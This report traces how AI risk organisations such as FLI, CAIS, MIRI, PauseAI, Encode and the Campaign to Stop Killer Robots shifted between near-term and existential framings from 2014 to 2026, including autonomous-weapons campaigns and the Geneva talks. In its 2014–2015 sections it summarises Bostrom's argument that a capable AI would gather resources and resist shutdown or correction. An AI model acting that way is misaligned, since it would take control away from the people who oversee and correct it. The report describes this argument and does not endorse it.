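# How the AI risk movement shifted between near-term and existential framings, and why

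## What the two framings are and who uses them

The AI risk movement is a loose collection of research institutes, advocacy groups, funders and volunteers who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm. One of its oldest organisations was founded in 2000, but most appeared after 2012. By 2026 its members were drafting bills, briefing legislators, buying advertisements and protesting outside company offices. They have never settled on one danger to warn about. Since about 2014 they have emphasised, at different times, weapons that select their own targets, human extinction, fake videos, chatbots that harm children and the loss of jobs, and the same organisation has often warned of two of these at once.

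A framing is the choice of which danger, victim and remedy a message puts first. A near-term framing leads with harms already happening or expected soon, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), biased automated decisions, job loss or harm to children. An existential framing leads with human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Both terms describe messages, so an organisation whose staff worry most about extinction can still use a near-term framing, and several do.

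### One message of each kind

The *Statement on AI Risk*, from the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is the best-known existential message. Its single sentence of 22 words calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". CAIS announced it on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a very short text might make this easier.

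The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another non-profit, used a near-term message in Protect What's Human, a campaign it launched on 9 February 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the campaign would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina and could cost up to $8 million. The advertisements praise the hands that built America. FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI was "already erasing human jobs" and influencing young minds. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, said that AI had invaded children's lives. The press release does not mention extinction. The nearest phrase, "extreme large-scale risks", is in FLI's standard description of itself at the end.

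### Where the framings differ

The CAIS statement warns of a risk to humanity as a whole and names no particular victims, while Protect What's Human features a bereaved mother, people who work with their hands, and families in five states. Near-term harms also fall unevenly. Some critics of extinction warnings argue that the harms of algorithms will probably be concentrated in minority groups, and that a warning about everyone leaves this out.

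The two framings differ less in timing than their names suggest. In autumn 2023, most researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of extinction from AI, answered a poll on when AI would match human abilities in general. Malo Bourgon, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, gave their median answer as nine years and the mean as 14.6. People with such expectations do not think of extinction as a distant problem. Thorburn and co-authors, in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), object to the usual labels partly on the grounds that discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, while failures of control could do significant harm within a decade. They add that "near-term" can sound belittling, as though people who care about bias were short-sighted. This report uses the label only as shorthand for what a message leads with.

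The two framings also rely on different kinds of evidence. Garcia's son died, and a court can examine what part the chatbot played. Economists can count jobs, even if they argue over the cause of a decline. Humanity has never gone extinct, so campaigners who warn of extinction have to rely on argument and on the standing of the people it convinces. This is why the list of names takes up most of the page where CAIS published its one-sentence statement.

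Campaigners who focus on near-term harms usually propose rules for particular products or uses, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes, tests of chatbots before release, or legal liability for the company. Those who warn of existential risk more often want a halt. Some want to pause the development of more powerful AI, and others want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The CAIS statement includes no remedy beyond making the problem a priority. That probably helped it attract the heads of AI companies, who could sign without agreeing to stop anything.

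Catastrophic misuse lies between the two framings. If someone used AI to build a biological weapon, the death toll could be enormous, but the culprit would be human and the remedies would look like ordinary regulation, such as audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The danger is closer to the existential kind in that nothing on that scale has happened, but it does not require an AI system that escapes control. The advocacy group Encode, in *Our values and priorities*, puts "deliberate misuse or the loss of human control" under one heading. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the separate lobbying arm of CAIS, leads with national security and American leadership in AI, and so presents a rather different danger from the one in the 2023 statement.

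In *Campaign launch* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described fully autonomous weapons as still a "prospect" and asked for a treaty to prohibit them. The campaign counts as near-term because the danger was close and concerned people whom a machine would decide to kill.

Many messages mix the framings. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI's open letter, asked whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to build minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Its main request was a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That pause would not have affected existing models that could already write propaganda. The letter therefore counts as existential, with near-term harms in support, though a reader going by the order of the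 questions could fairly call it mixed.

### The safety and ethics communities

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. The AI ethics community consists of researchers and campaigners whose main concern is present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Thorburn and co-authors write that the ethics community grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. The problems the safety community studies go back to mid-twentieth-century control theory, but many of its current members come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, or from the rationality community, a largely online circle interested in clearer reasoning.

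The safety and ethics communities disagree mainly about how likely it is that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Most people in the safety community expect this, while people in the ethics community tend to think it negligibly likely, or impossible, for the foreseeable future. That estimate determines how urgent they think the problem is, how much money it deserves and which regulations are proportionate. It also affects trust, since someone who finds the danger absurd will look for another motive in those who raise it. The way people raise the disagreement can strain relations further. Thorburn and co-authors heard of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people point-blank why they dismissed uncontrollable AI, which their hosts experienced as interrogation. The same authors call the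 picture of two opposed camps a false binary, and several of the organisations below would be hard to place in either camp.

### The main organisations

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, has worked since May 2014 through open letters, grants, short films and campaigns, many of which it lists in *Our history*.
- MIRI, in Berkeley, California, does research and public outreach intended to prevent human extinction from superintelligence; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000.
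- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) combines research and advocacy, and lobbies through its Action Fund.
- PauseAI is a volunteer protest network that Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and it has national chapters from Sweden to Kenya.
- ControlAI, a non-profit in Britain and the United States, drafts bills, briefs lawmakers and makes videos about the danger of extinction from superintelligence, as it sets out in *About Us*.
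- Encode lobbies for state and federal AI laws; Sneha Revanur created it in July 2020, when she was in high school, and it long used the name Encode Justice.
- The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since its public launch in 2013; Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* names Human Rights Watch as its coordinator until 2021.

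The last of these comes from neither AI community. Its founders included groups that had campaigned successfully against landmines and cluster munitions.

### Inside strategy, public strategy and salience

An organisation chooses which audience to address as well as which danger to emphasise. An organisation with an inside strategy seeks influence through experts, officials and companies and does little public campaigning, while one with a public strategy raises public concern and tries to turn it into political pressure.

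Advocates can use either framing with the public or with policymakers. PauseAI holds street protests about extinction risk, while FLI's Protect What's Human uses television to reach voters with concerns about jobs and children. The CAIS Action Fund convenes lawmakers and security experts. ControlAI addresses both audiences, producing videos for the public and briefing lawmakers. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.

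A public strategy depends on salience, which means how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Legislators have little to fear from voters who agree with a policy but vote on something else. Pollsters find agreement far more easily than salience. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles from a broad coalition, comes with a poll of 1,004 likely voters, of whom 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe and 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Large majorities supported both the existential and the near-term demand, but the poll doesn't show whether any of these voters would choose a candidate based on AI or rank it above rent and health care.

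### What counts as a documented shift

A shift in framing counts as documented when an organisation has changed its open letters, the wording of its campaign pages, the policies it requests, its spending or its staffing, all of which outsiders can check. A commentator's impression that the movement has switched subjects can prompt a search for such evidence but cannot replace it.

Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research at MIRI, that MIRI was expanding its communications team, and that it now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One colleague disagreed in the notes, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage. MIRI changed the remedy it sought and the audience it addressed, but the danger it described was still extinction, so this was a change of strategy and only partly a change of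 framing.

Encode has warned about both current and emerging risks for years, though the order of its priorities has changed. *Encode Justice NC* (2024), a profile by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, described a youth movement for "safe, equitable AI" and mentioned algorithmic bias, misinformation and democratic erosion. An older page by Encode lists testimony in favour of restricting facial recognition. By 2026 the group's list of priorities began with AI-enabled catastrophe and put the safety of children and families second. Encode had already rejected any choice between current and emerging risks in an October 2023 joint letter with FLI, which the older page also features.

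Organisations' own pages can mislead about dates. FLI released an open letter on autonomous weapons in July 2015, but its history of itself omits the letter and its *Archives* date it February 2016. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, is dated 27 March 2026, but *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025. A new campaign also doesn't prove that an old one ended. In the first two months of 2024, FLI launched a campaign against deepfakes, joined an open letter on existential threats and started a newsletter about autonomous weapons.

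### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

The table lists the framing each campaign put first. "Between" marks messages about catastrophic risk that cover both misuse and loss of control. One 2025 entry fits no category. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, joined Encode and two others in leading 77 organisations against the state-law moratorium, a proposal in the US Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

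| Year | Organisation | Campaign | Leading framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Stop Killer Robots | Treaty on autonomous weapons (since 2013) | Near-term |
| 2014 | FLI | Founding, to steer technology away from extreme risks | Existential |
| 2015 | FLI | Open letter on research priorities; first research grants | Neither: safe and beneficial AI |
| 2015 | FLI | Open letter on autonomous weapons | Near-term |
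| 2017 | FLI | *Slaughterbots*, a film about autonomous weapons | Near-term |
| 2020 | Encode | Founding; early work on facial recognition | Near-term |
| 2021 | FLI | $25 million grant programme on existential risks | Existential |
| 2021 | FLI | Second *Slaughterbots* film | Near-term |
| 2023 | FLI | Open letter for a six-month pause | Existential, near-term in support |
| 2023 | CAIS | Statement on AI Risk | Existential |
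| 2023 | PauseAI | Founding; first protest, in Brussels | Existential |
| 2023 | FLI, Encode | Joint open letter on AI licensing | Both |
| 2024 | MIRI | New strategy: an international halt | Existential |
| 2024 | FLI, ControlAI, Encode and others | Campaign to Ban Deepfakes | Near-term |
| 2024 | ControlAI | Briefings of lawmakers (from December) | Existential |
| 2025 | Common Sense Media, Encode and others | Letter against the state-law moratorium | Neither: states' power to act |
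| 2025 | Encode | California's SB 53, on transparency for advanced AI | Between |
| 2025 | FLI | Statement on Superintelligence | Existential |
| 2026 | FLI | Protect What's Human | Near-term |
| 2026 | FLI and coalition | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Both |
| 2026 | Encode | Illinois's SB 315, on audits of AI companies | Between |

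## Quiet persuasion of researchers and officials, 2014 to 2022

Before 2023, the organisations that most feared human extinction from AI ran almost no public campaigns about it. Their members discussed the danger openly in books, podcasts and online forums. In documents for AI researchers and governments, the organisations usually asked for research and forward planning, and mentioned extinction near the end or not at all.

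### The warnings of 2014

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine could be extremely capable and still pursue almost any goal. Whatever the goal, more resources would help the machine achieve it and a shutdown would stop it from doing so, so the machine would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. If it were far more capable than people, it might succeed. Its builders would therefore have to give it goals compatible with human survival before it became that powerful, which Bostrom considered a very hard, unsolved problem.

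The book became a New York Times best-seller. A few months before it came out, the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of FLI. They argued that AI's long-term effect would depend on whether anyone could control it at all. In October 2014 Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

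Most AI researchers were unpersuaded. Many dismissed the book as philosophy, and some specialists in deep learning, the neural-network method behind the recent advances, discounted Russell's views because they associated him with older methods. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Yoshua Bengio first dismissed the idea, then accepted that a few people should work on it, though he thought other problems were more pressing.

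### Why they avoided a public campaign

Few people wrote down their reasons at the time, so most of the explanations come from later accounts. According to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the community feared that public or political attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity also has to argue that AI could be immensely powerful, and a government or company that accepts this may decide to build it first. This fear does date from the period. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), a writer with long-standing ties to the rationality community, recalls making this argument in 2013 to two of its leaders, one of them the head of MIRI. He says both already knew the argument and agreed that raising awareness might well make things worse.

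People in the movement also feared ridicule, and the reception of Bostrom's book gave them good reason to. One commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a post on the rationality community's forum LessWrong, described the community's habits as "essentially a trauma response" to two decades of neglect by scientists. Another wrote that people still avoided talking about an AI takeover because they did not want to look silly or "sci-fi".

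The community also believed that very few people would decide the outcome. According to Transformer, members saw little point in explaining advanced AI to a public that was not drafting policy, and preferred long technical posts and private meetings with researchers, executives and officials. For years many of them expected little even from governments. They hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and persuade whoever built the first very powerful system to use the solution.

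Fear of starting a race to build the technology is a weaker reason for choosing quiet persuasion than it seems. That fear is a reason not to alarm anyone who could build it, including the heads of AI companies. They were the people best able to build it, and quiet persuasion was aimed at them.

### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

FLI brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The guests included Musk and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company Google had bought the year before. FLI admitted no journalists and, as its *AI conference* (2015) explains, shared nobody's remarks without permission. It also kept the event private until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, an early 2015 LessWrong post. The writer was delighted and expected another extraordinary year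 for "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

The open letter that came out of the conference was unlikely to alarm anyone. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), FLI wrote that the potential benefits were "huge" and might include the end of disease and poverty. It recommended research on how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The nearest thing to a warning is the requirement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence".

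This mildness helped the letter attract prominent signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, all signed while they were playing down the danger in public. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the DeepMind founders and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also signed. When *AI Magazine* (2015) reprinted the letter, its editor counted nearly 7,000 signatures. These are evidence of wide agreement that research on safe and useful AI was worth doing, but not of how many signatories feared extinction.

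FLI attached a longer document with the same title, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted. It begins with short-term priorities, including unemployment, inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The long-term section starts on the fifth page. It justifies research on very capable AI by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. It then restates much of Bostrom's argument in engineering terms: a system that chooses the best actions for a task would "rationally avoid" changes such as deactivation, so researchers should look for designs that accept correction.

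A careful reader could find the existential argument in the document, but its most frightening version appears in a quotation. Just before the conclusion, the document quotes a Stanford study that asked whether superintelligent systems might one day "threaten humanity". Beside this it quotes an earlier panel of AI scientists, who had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines.

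Caution about reputation may not explain all of this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, so he had no obvious reason to avoid discussing existential risk. Yet when Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained the letter in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he too began with automated jobs, accidents involving self-driving cars, and weapons. He called human-level AI potentially the riskiest invention in history but added that, according to most experts, "luckily, we're decades away at least". A research programme was a reasonable request from people who expected to have that much time. He also wrote that the public needed a place in the discussion, though neither the conference nor the letter gave it much of one.

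### The Asilomar Principles and California

Existential risk appears by name in the principles that FLI developed at its next conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017. The first 18 of the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with research, ethics and values, including privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five come under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Under Principle 21, planning against AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", should be in proportion to "their expected impact". This qualification made the principle easy to sign, because expected impact depends on probability as well as harm. A researcher who thought extinction practically impossible could agree and conclude that almost no planning was necessary.

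Under Principle 23, superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". So in 2017 FLI was setting conditions for building superintelligence, whereas by 2025 it wanted it prohibited.

Even this wording drew the comparisons the community had dreaded. GeekWire, a technology news site, connected some of the principles with fears of a "Terminator-style takeover" and said the last two could inspire science-fiction plots. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, objected that the principles were much too narrow in requiring explanations only when AI caused harm or helped to decide court cases. He thought that people would be unable to perceive much of what advanced AI did, and wanted developers to be open about what such systems were for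 and how they worked.

In August 2018 California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles. Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member behind the resolution, told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. The inside strategy was meant to work this way, with researchers persuading other researchers and a politician then relying on their names. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reported that the state Senate voted for the resolution unanimously. More than 60 Assembly members co-authored it, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly.

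*23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expressed the California Legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. FLI calls this "legislation" in its history of itself, but a resolution of this kind imposes no duties on AI companies, so unanimous support was easy to get. The Assembly later took up a nearly identical measure to express its "continued support".

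### The 2020 letter to the European Commission

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI and asked for comments. FLI replied in June with an open letter from more than 120 experts. The *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) urged the Commission to resist industry lobbying and to consider AI "in the forms it is likely to take" as well as existing systems. FLI wrote that future systems would be more capable, more flexible and more general, "in short, more intelligent!" The letter's examples of problems were unpredictable recommendation tools, and software agents that took people's jobs or impersonated them. The word "existential" occurs only in the affiliations of signatories, several of whom worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

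Although FLI spoke of foresight to the Commission, it talked openly about extinction with its followers. *FLI June 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which told supporters about the letter, also advertised a podcast in which Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed whether superintelligent AI would "pose an existential risk to humanity".

Other groups were advising Brussels at the same time. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote CSER's *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2020), and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI sent its own *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). FLI also helped the EU develop a checklist for trustworthy AI, as it notes in *European Union*. In March 2022 Tegmark testified to the European Parliament about general-purpose AI, for which the EU later adopted rules.

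### A research field, and people in useful places

The clearest result of these years was a new research field. In 2014, a young scientist who worried about losing control of AI risked being laughed at. By 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had turned that worry into technical questions about machine learning, researchers had held the first workshop on AI safety at a major machine-learning conference, and FLI and other funders were paying for such work. Scientists at large had begun to treat safety as a legitimate subject of study, though they had not come to fear extinction.

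Effective altruists also invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences from 2015, and Landau-Taylor credits them with supplying a substantial share of the laboratories' best researchers. He lists members of the community in the American and British governments and in policy institutes. One of them was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute and by 2025 led the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US government.

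It is harder to say what these people achieved. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) found that officials in the United States, Britain, the EU and, to a lesser extent, Japan held concerns that had begun in the AI safety community. He also judged that regulation had not substantially changed the AI laboratories' long-term ambitions.

### OpenAI and the charge of insularity

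Critics make the more serious charge that the inside strategy sped up the technology it was supposed to make safe. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) called those who warn of extinction some of the AI industry's biggest champions. In Landau-Taylor's more detailed account, Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders at an event run by the organisation that became MIRI. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever both signed the Puerto Rico letter and within a year had helped to found OpenAI, whose founders, he writes, took their belief in the power of machine intelligence from Yudkowsky's arguments. On this account, the 2013 warning about a race was correct, except that the race was between American companies seeking profit rather than between nations, as people had imagined.

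The connections are real, and Transformer also lists Bostrom's book among the motives for founding OpenAI. Nobody can establish how much later powerful AI would have arrived without these connections. Deep learning had been advancing quickly since 2012, and Google already owned DeepMind. Concern about safety probably affected who entered the race and when, but commercial interest could have produced a race by itself. The charge also extends beyond the inside strategy, since Bostrom's book and Musk's remarks were public.

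Many people inside the community share some of these regrets. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by the research organisation FAR.AI in 2024, asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the community had made. Nine thought it relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it too insular. Five said the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Three said the community had underestimated what it could achieve through public support and policy. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders could not easily tell the community's stated motives from plain power-seeking.

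These were loosely structured conversations with a small, hand-picked group. The interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone, so the numbers are minimums. The experts also disagreed with one another. Four complained that some people in the community were too extreme or too strange, while another thought his colleagues were too afraid of sensational language. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made the public and policymakers pay attention to AI.

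### The case for the inside strategy

Some members of the community think the early caution was right for its time. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* argued that the first people to worry about AI were technically gifted but politically inept. If they had gone into policy early, they would probably have failed and might have caused several more accidents like the Puerto Rico conference, which the commenter blamed for OpenAI. By this reasoning, it made sense to wait for people with political skills to join. On LessWrong, a reader replying to Landau-Taylor questioned whether the community could ever have had a single plan, given how many different people were reacting to the same news.

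The later careers of the 2015 signatories also offer some support. Hinton and Bengio signed a letter about pitfalls when they thought the danger was remote, and in 2023 they signed the CAIS statement, which warned of extinction. In the years between, the community had built a field that they could take seriously. The letter may have had little to do with their change of mind, since much else happened in those years, above all the arrival of systems like ChatGPT. Even so, neither of them would probably have signed a warning of extinction in 2015.

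Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, gives reasons for quiet persuasion that are not specific to the conditions of 2015. He told Transformer that a popular movement would have to take up everyone's grievances and would end up dropping existential risk, the one concern it existed to address. He thinks the community's main assets are its reputation for expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could destroy both. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, called this attitude "anti-politics" and answered that Congress would legislate on AI anyway, for whichever groups turned up. Leicht admits that his approach leaves a wide gap in understanding between insiders and everybody else, and that he has no solution to it.

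## Autonomous weapons as the first public campaign

In July 2015, six months after its closed conference in Puerto Rico, FLI helped launch its first campaign aimed at the general public. The campaign opposed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Its letter called on governments to ban these weapons, whereas FLI's January letter had called on researchers to study a problem. The organisers presented the July letter at a press conference that anyone could watch online.

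### The 2015 letter

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, announced the letter on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. As Huddleston reported in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2015), the signatories expected autonomous weapons "within years, not decades" and called them "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms".

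The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would spread more easily than nuclear weapons because they don't require costly, hard-to-obtain materials. Once one major power developed them, others would follow, and mass production would make them cheap. They would then reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords planning ethnic cleansing could buy them. The signatories' example was a small, armed four-rotor drone that hunts down people who meet set criteria. On this reasoning, a ban had to come before the arms race began.

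The signatories requested a fairly narrow ban. The letter on the Future of Life Institute's website calls for prohibiting "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". An accompanying essay in The Conversation (2015) said armed forces could still use any technology to defend themselves. The signatories also thought AI could make battlefields safer for civilians.

In *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), Tegmark counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, including 14 current and past presidents of organisations in the field, and more than 11,000 other people. By January 2016, 3,037 researchers and over 17,000 others had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots. The signatories included Musk, Hawking, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and AI researchers at Google and Facebook. Two founders of the Cambridge centre for existential risk (CSER)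 also signed, according to the centre's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The letter contains nothing about extinction or superintelligence.

### Why FLI began with weapons

GBH (2015), a public broadcaster in Boston, reported that the letter was Russell's idea, and Tegmark wrote only that FLI had "helped organize" it. FLI had already listed autonomous weapons among its short-term research priorities in January.

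The people behind the letter gave several reasons for it at the time, including the harm autonomous weapons could do and the United Nations talks already under way in Geneva, where governments had met that April. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that the letter should "help move the UN talks along".

The signatories also appealed to the interests of AI researchers. They warned that if a few people built such weapons, the whole field could suffer "a major public backlash against AI" (reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*). As precedent, they cited chemists' and biologists' support for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and most physicists' support for the ban on blinding lasers (Stop Killer Robots, 2015). Tegmark told a reporter that the signatories were the experts building the technology, "saying they don't want anything to do with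 this".

In November 2020, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre gave further reasons in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He had the impression that many effective altruists doubted the subject's importance. He argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, could make war between great powers more likely, and were an early test of whether governments could agree to control AI at all.

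In 2015 the signatories cited old treaties as models for a weapons ban, while Aguirre hoped a weapons ban would become a model for governing more powerful AI. His essay is good evidence of FLI's thinking in 2020 but weaker evidence of why it began the campaign in 2015.

FLI may also have chosen weapons because researchers who dismissed talk of extinction could still oppose killer drones, which let it campaign loudly without inviting ridicule. The signatures suggest this, though neither the letter nor Tegmark's announcement gives it as a reason. A much later framing experiment found that reading about AI in warfare also raised concern about extinction, but FLI could not have known this in 2015.

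### The films and the pledge

FLI's short film *Slaughterbots*, made with Russell, came out in November 2017, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed it at the UN in Geneva that month. It opens with a product launch, where a company head presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the target's skull. News reports then show unknown attackers using swarms of these drones to kill politicians from one party and students who had shared a political video. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technologies already exist and only need to be combined and made smaller.

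In July 2018 FLI published a pledge to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind, its founders and Musk signed it. Unlike the 2015 letter, which had asked governments to act, the pledge committed the people and companies who might build the weapons, though nobody could enforce it. A second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, appeared in late 2021, shortly before governments were due to decide in Geneva on the next step.

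The best-known criticism of the first film came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons. In the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017, he said the story depended on four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work against them, that governments would fail to keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. He considered these questionable at best. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and a colleague replied in the same magazine. They argued mainly that a weapon needing no human supervision lets a few people launch an attack of almost any size.

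FLI's predictions about the technology have proved more accurate than its film's depiction of massacres. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cited activists who believed that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts, but noted that they had not been widely deployed. FLI nevertheless still uses the film's vocabulary, now to describe current events. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians", which is more than the evidence clearly supports. Swissinfo reported before the November 2026 conference that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons. Reports of AI-assisted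 drones in Ukraine did not rule out human control.

### The humanitarian case

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots based its argument on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare the wounded. Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine could reliably recognise, for instance, a soldier too badly hurt to fight. The Campaign also insists on human control over the use of force. In 2021 its spokesperson Jones promised to keep rejecting "digital dehumanisation", by which the Campaign means technology that reduces the value of human beings. Its website has sections on how autonomous weapons could reinforce racial bias and on their effects by gender. These concerns are close to those of the AI ethics community.

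The two approaches often supported each other. FLI brought the support of thousands of AI researchers, whom diplomats could not easily accuse of misunderstanding the technology, while the Campaign had access to the talks and years of experience with treaties. Some people used both arguments. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had long worked with the Campaign, backed FLI's letter within days in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in Scientific American, arguing that the weapons could threaten global security.

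The humanitarian case also conflicted with the one made in *Slaughterbots*. Part of the humanitarian case is that machines will kill the wrong people, but in the film they kill exactly the people their owners choose. A government that accepts the first argument might conclude that better sensors would solve the problem, while the film implies that better sensors would make it worse. The principle of human control avoids this conflict because it applies to both accurate and inaccurate weapons. The letter also covered only "offensive" weapons, while the Campaign objected to any weapon that removed people from the decision to kill.

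By 2026 the arguments had partly merged. The Associated Press reported that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups were presenting autonomous weapons as an existential question. The ICRC justified its call for a treaty partly by saying that AI had shown it might act outside the control of its developers and users.

### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). As Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), governments adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed only at fighters. They add a separate protocol, in effect a small treaty, for each type of weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war, which made the CCW look like a suitable place to ban autonomous weapons.

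The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In December 2021, after eight years of talks, its Sixth Review Conference ended without agreement on binding rules. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States in particular and said campaigners now thought a separate process might be necessary. Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* quoted the Campaign's complaint that the outcome ignored the will of most states. In 2024 Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers, so the members met informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

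Expert work continued, and in 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating a treaty. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

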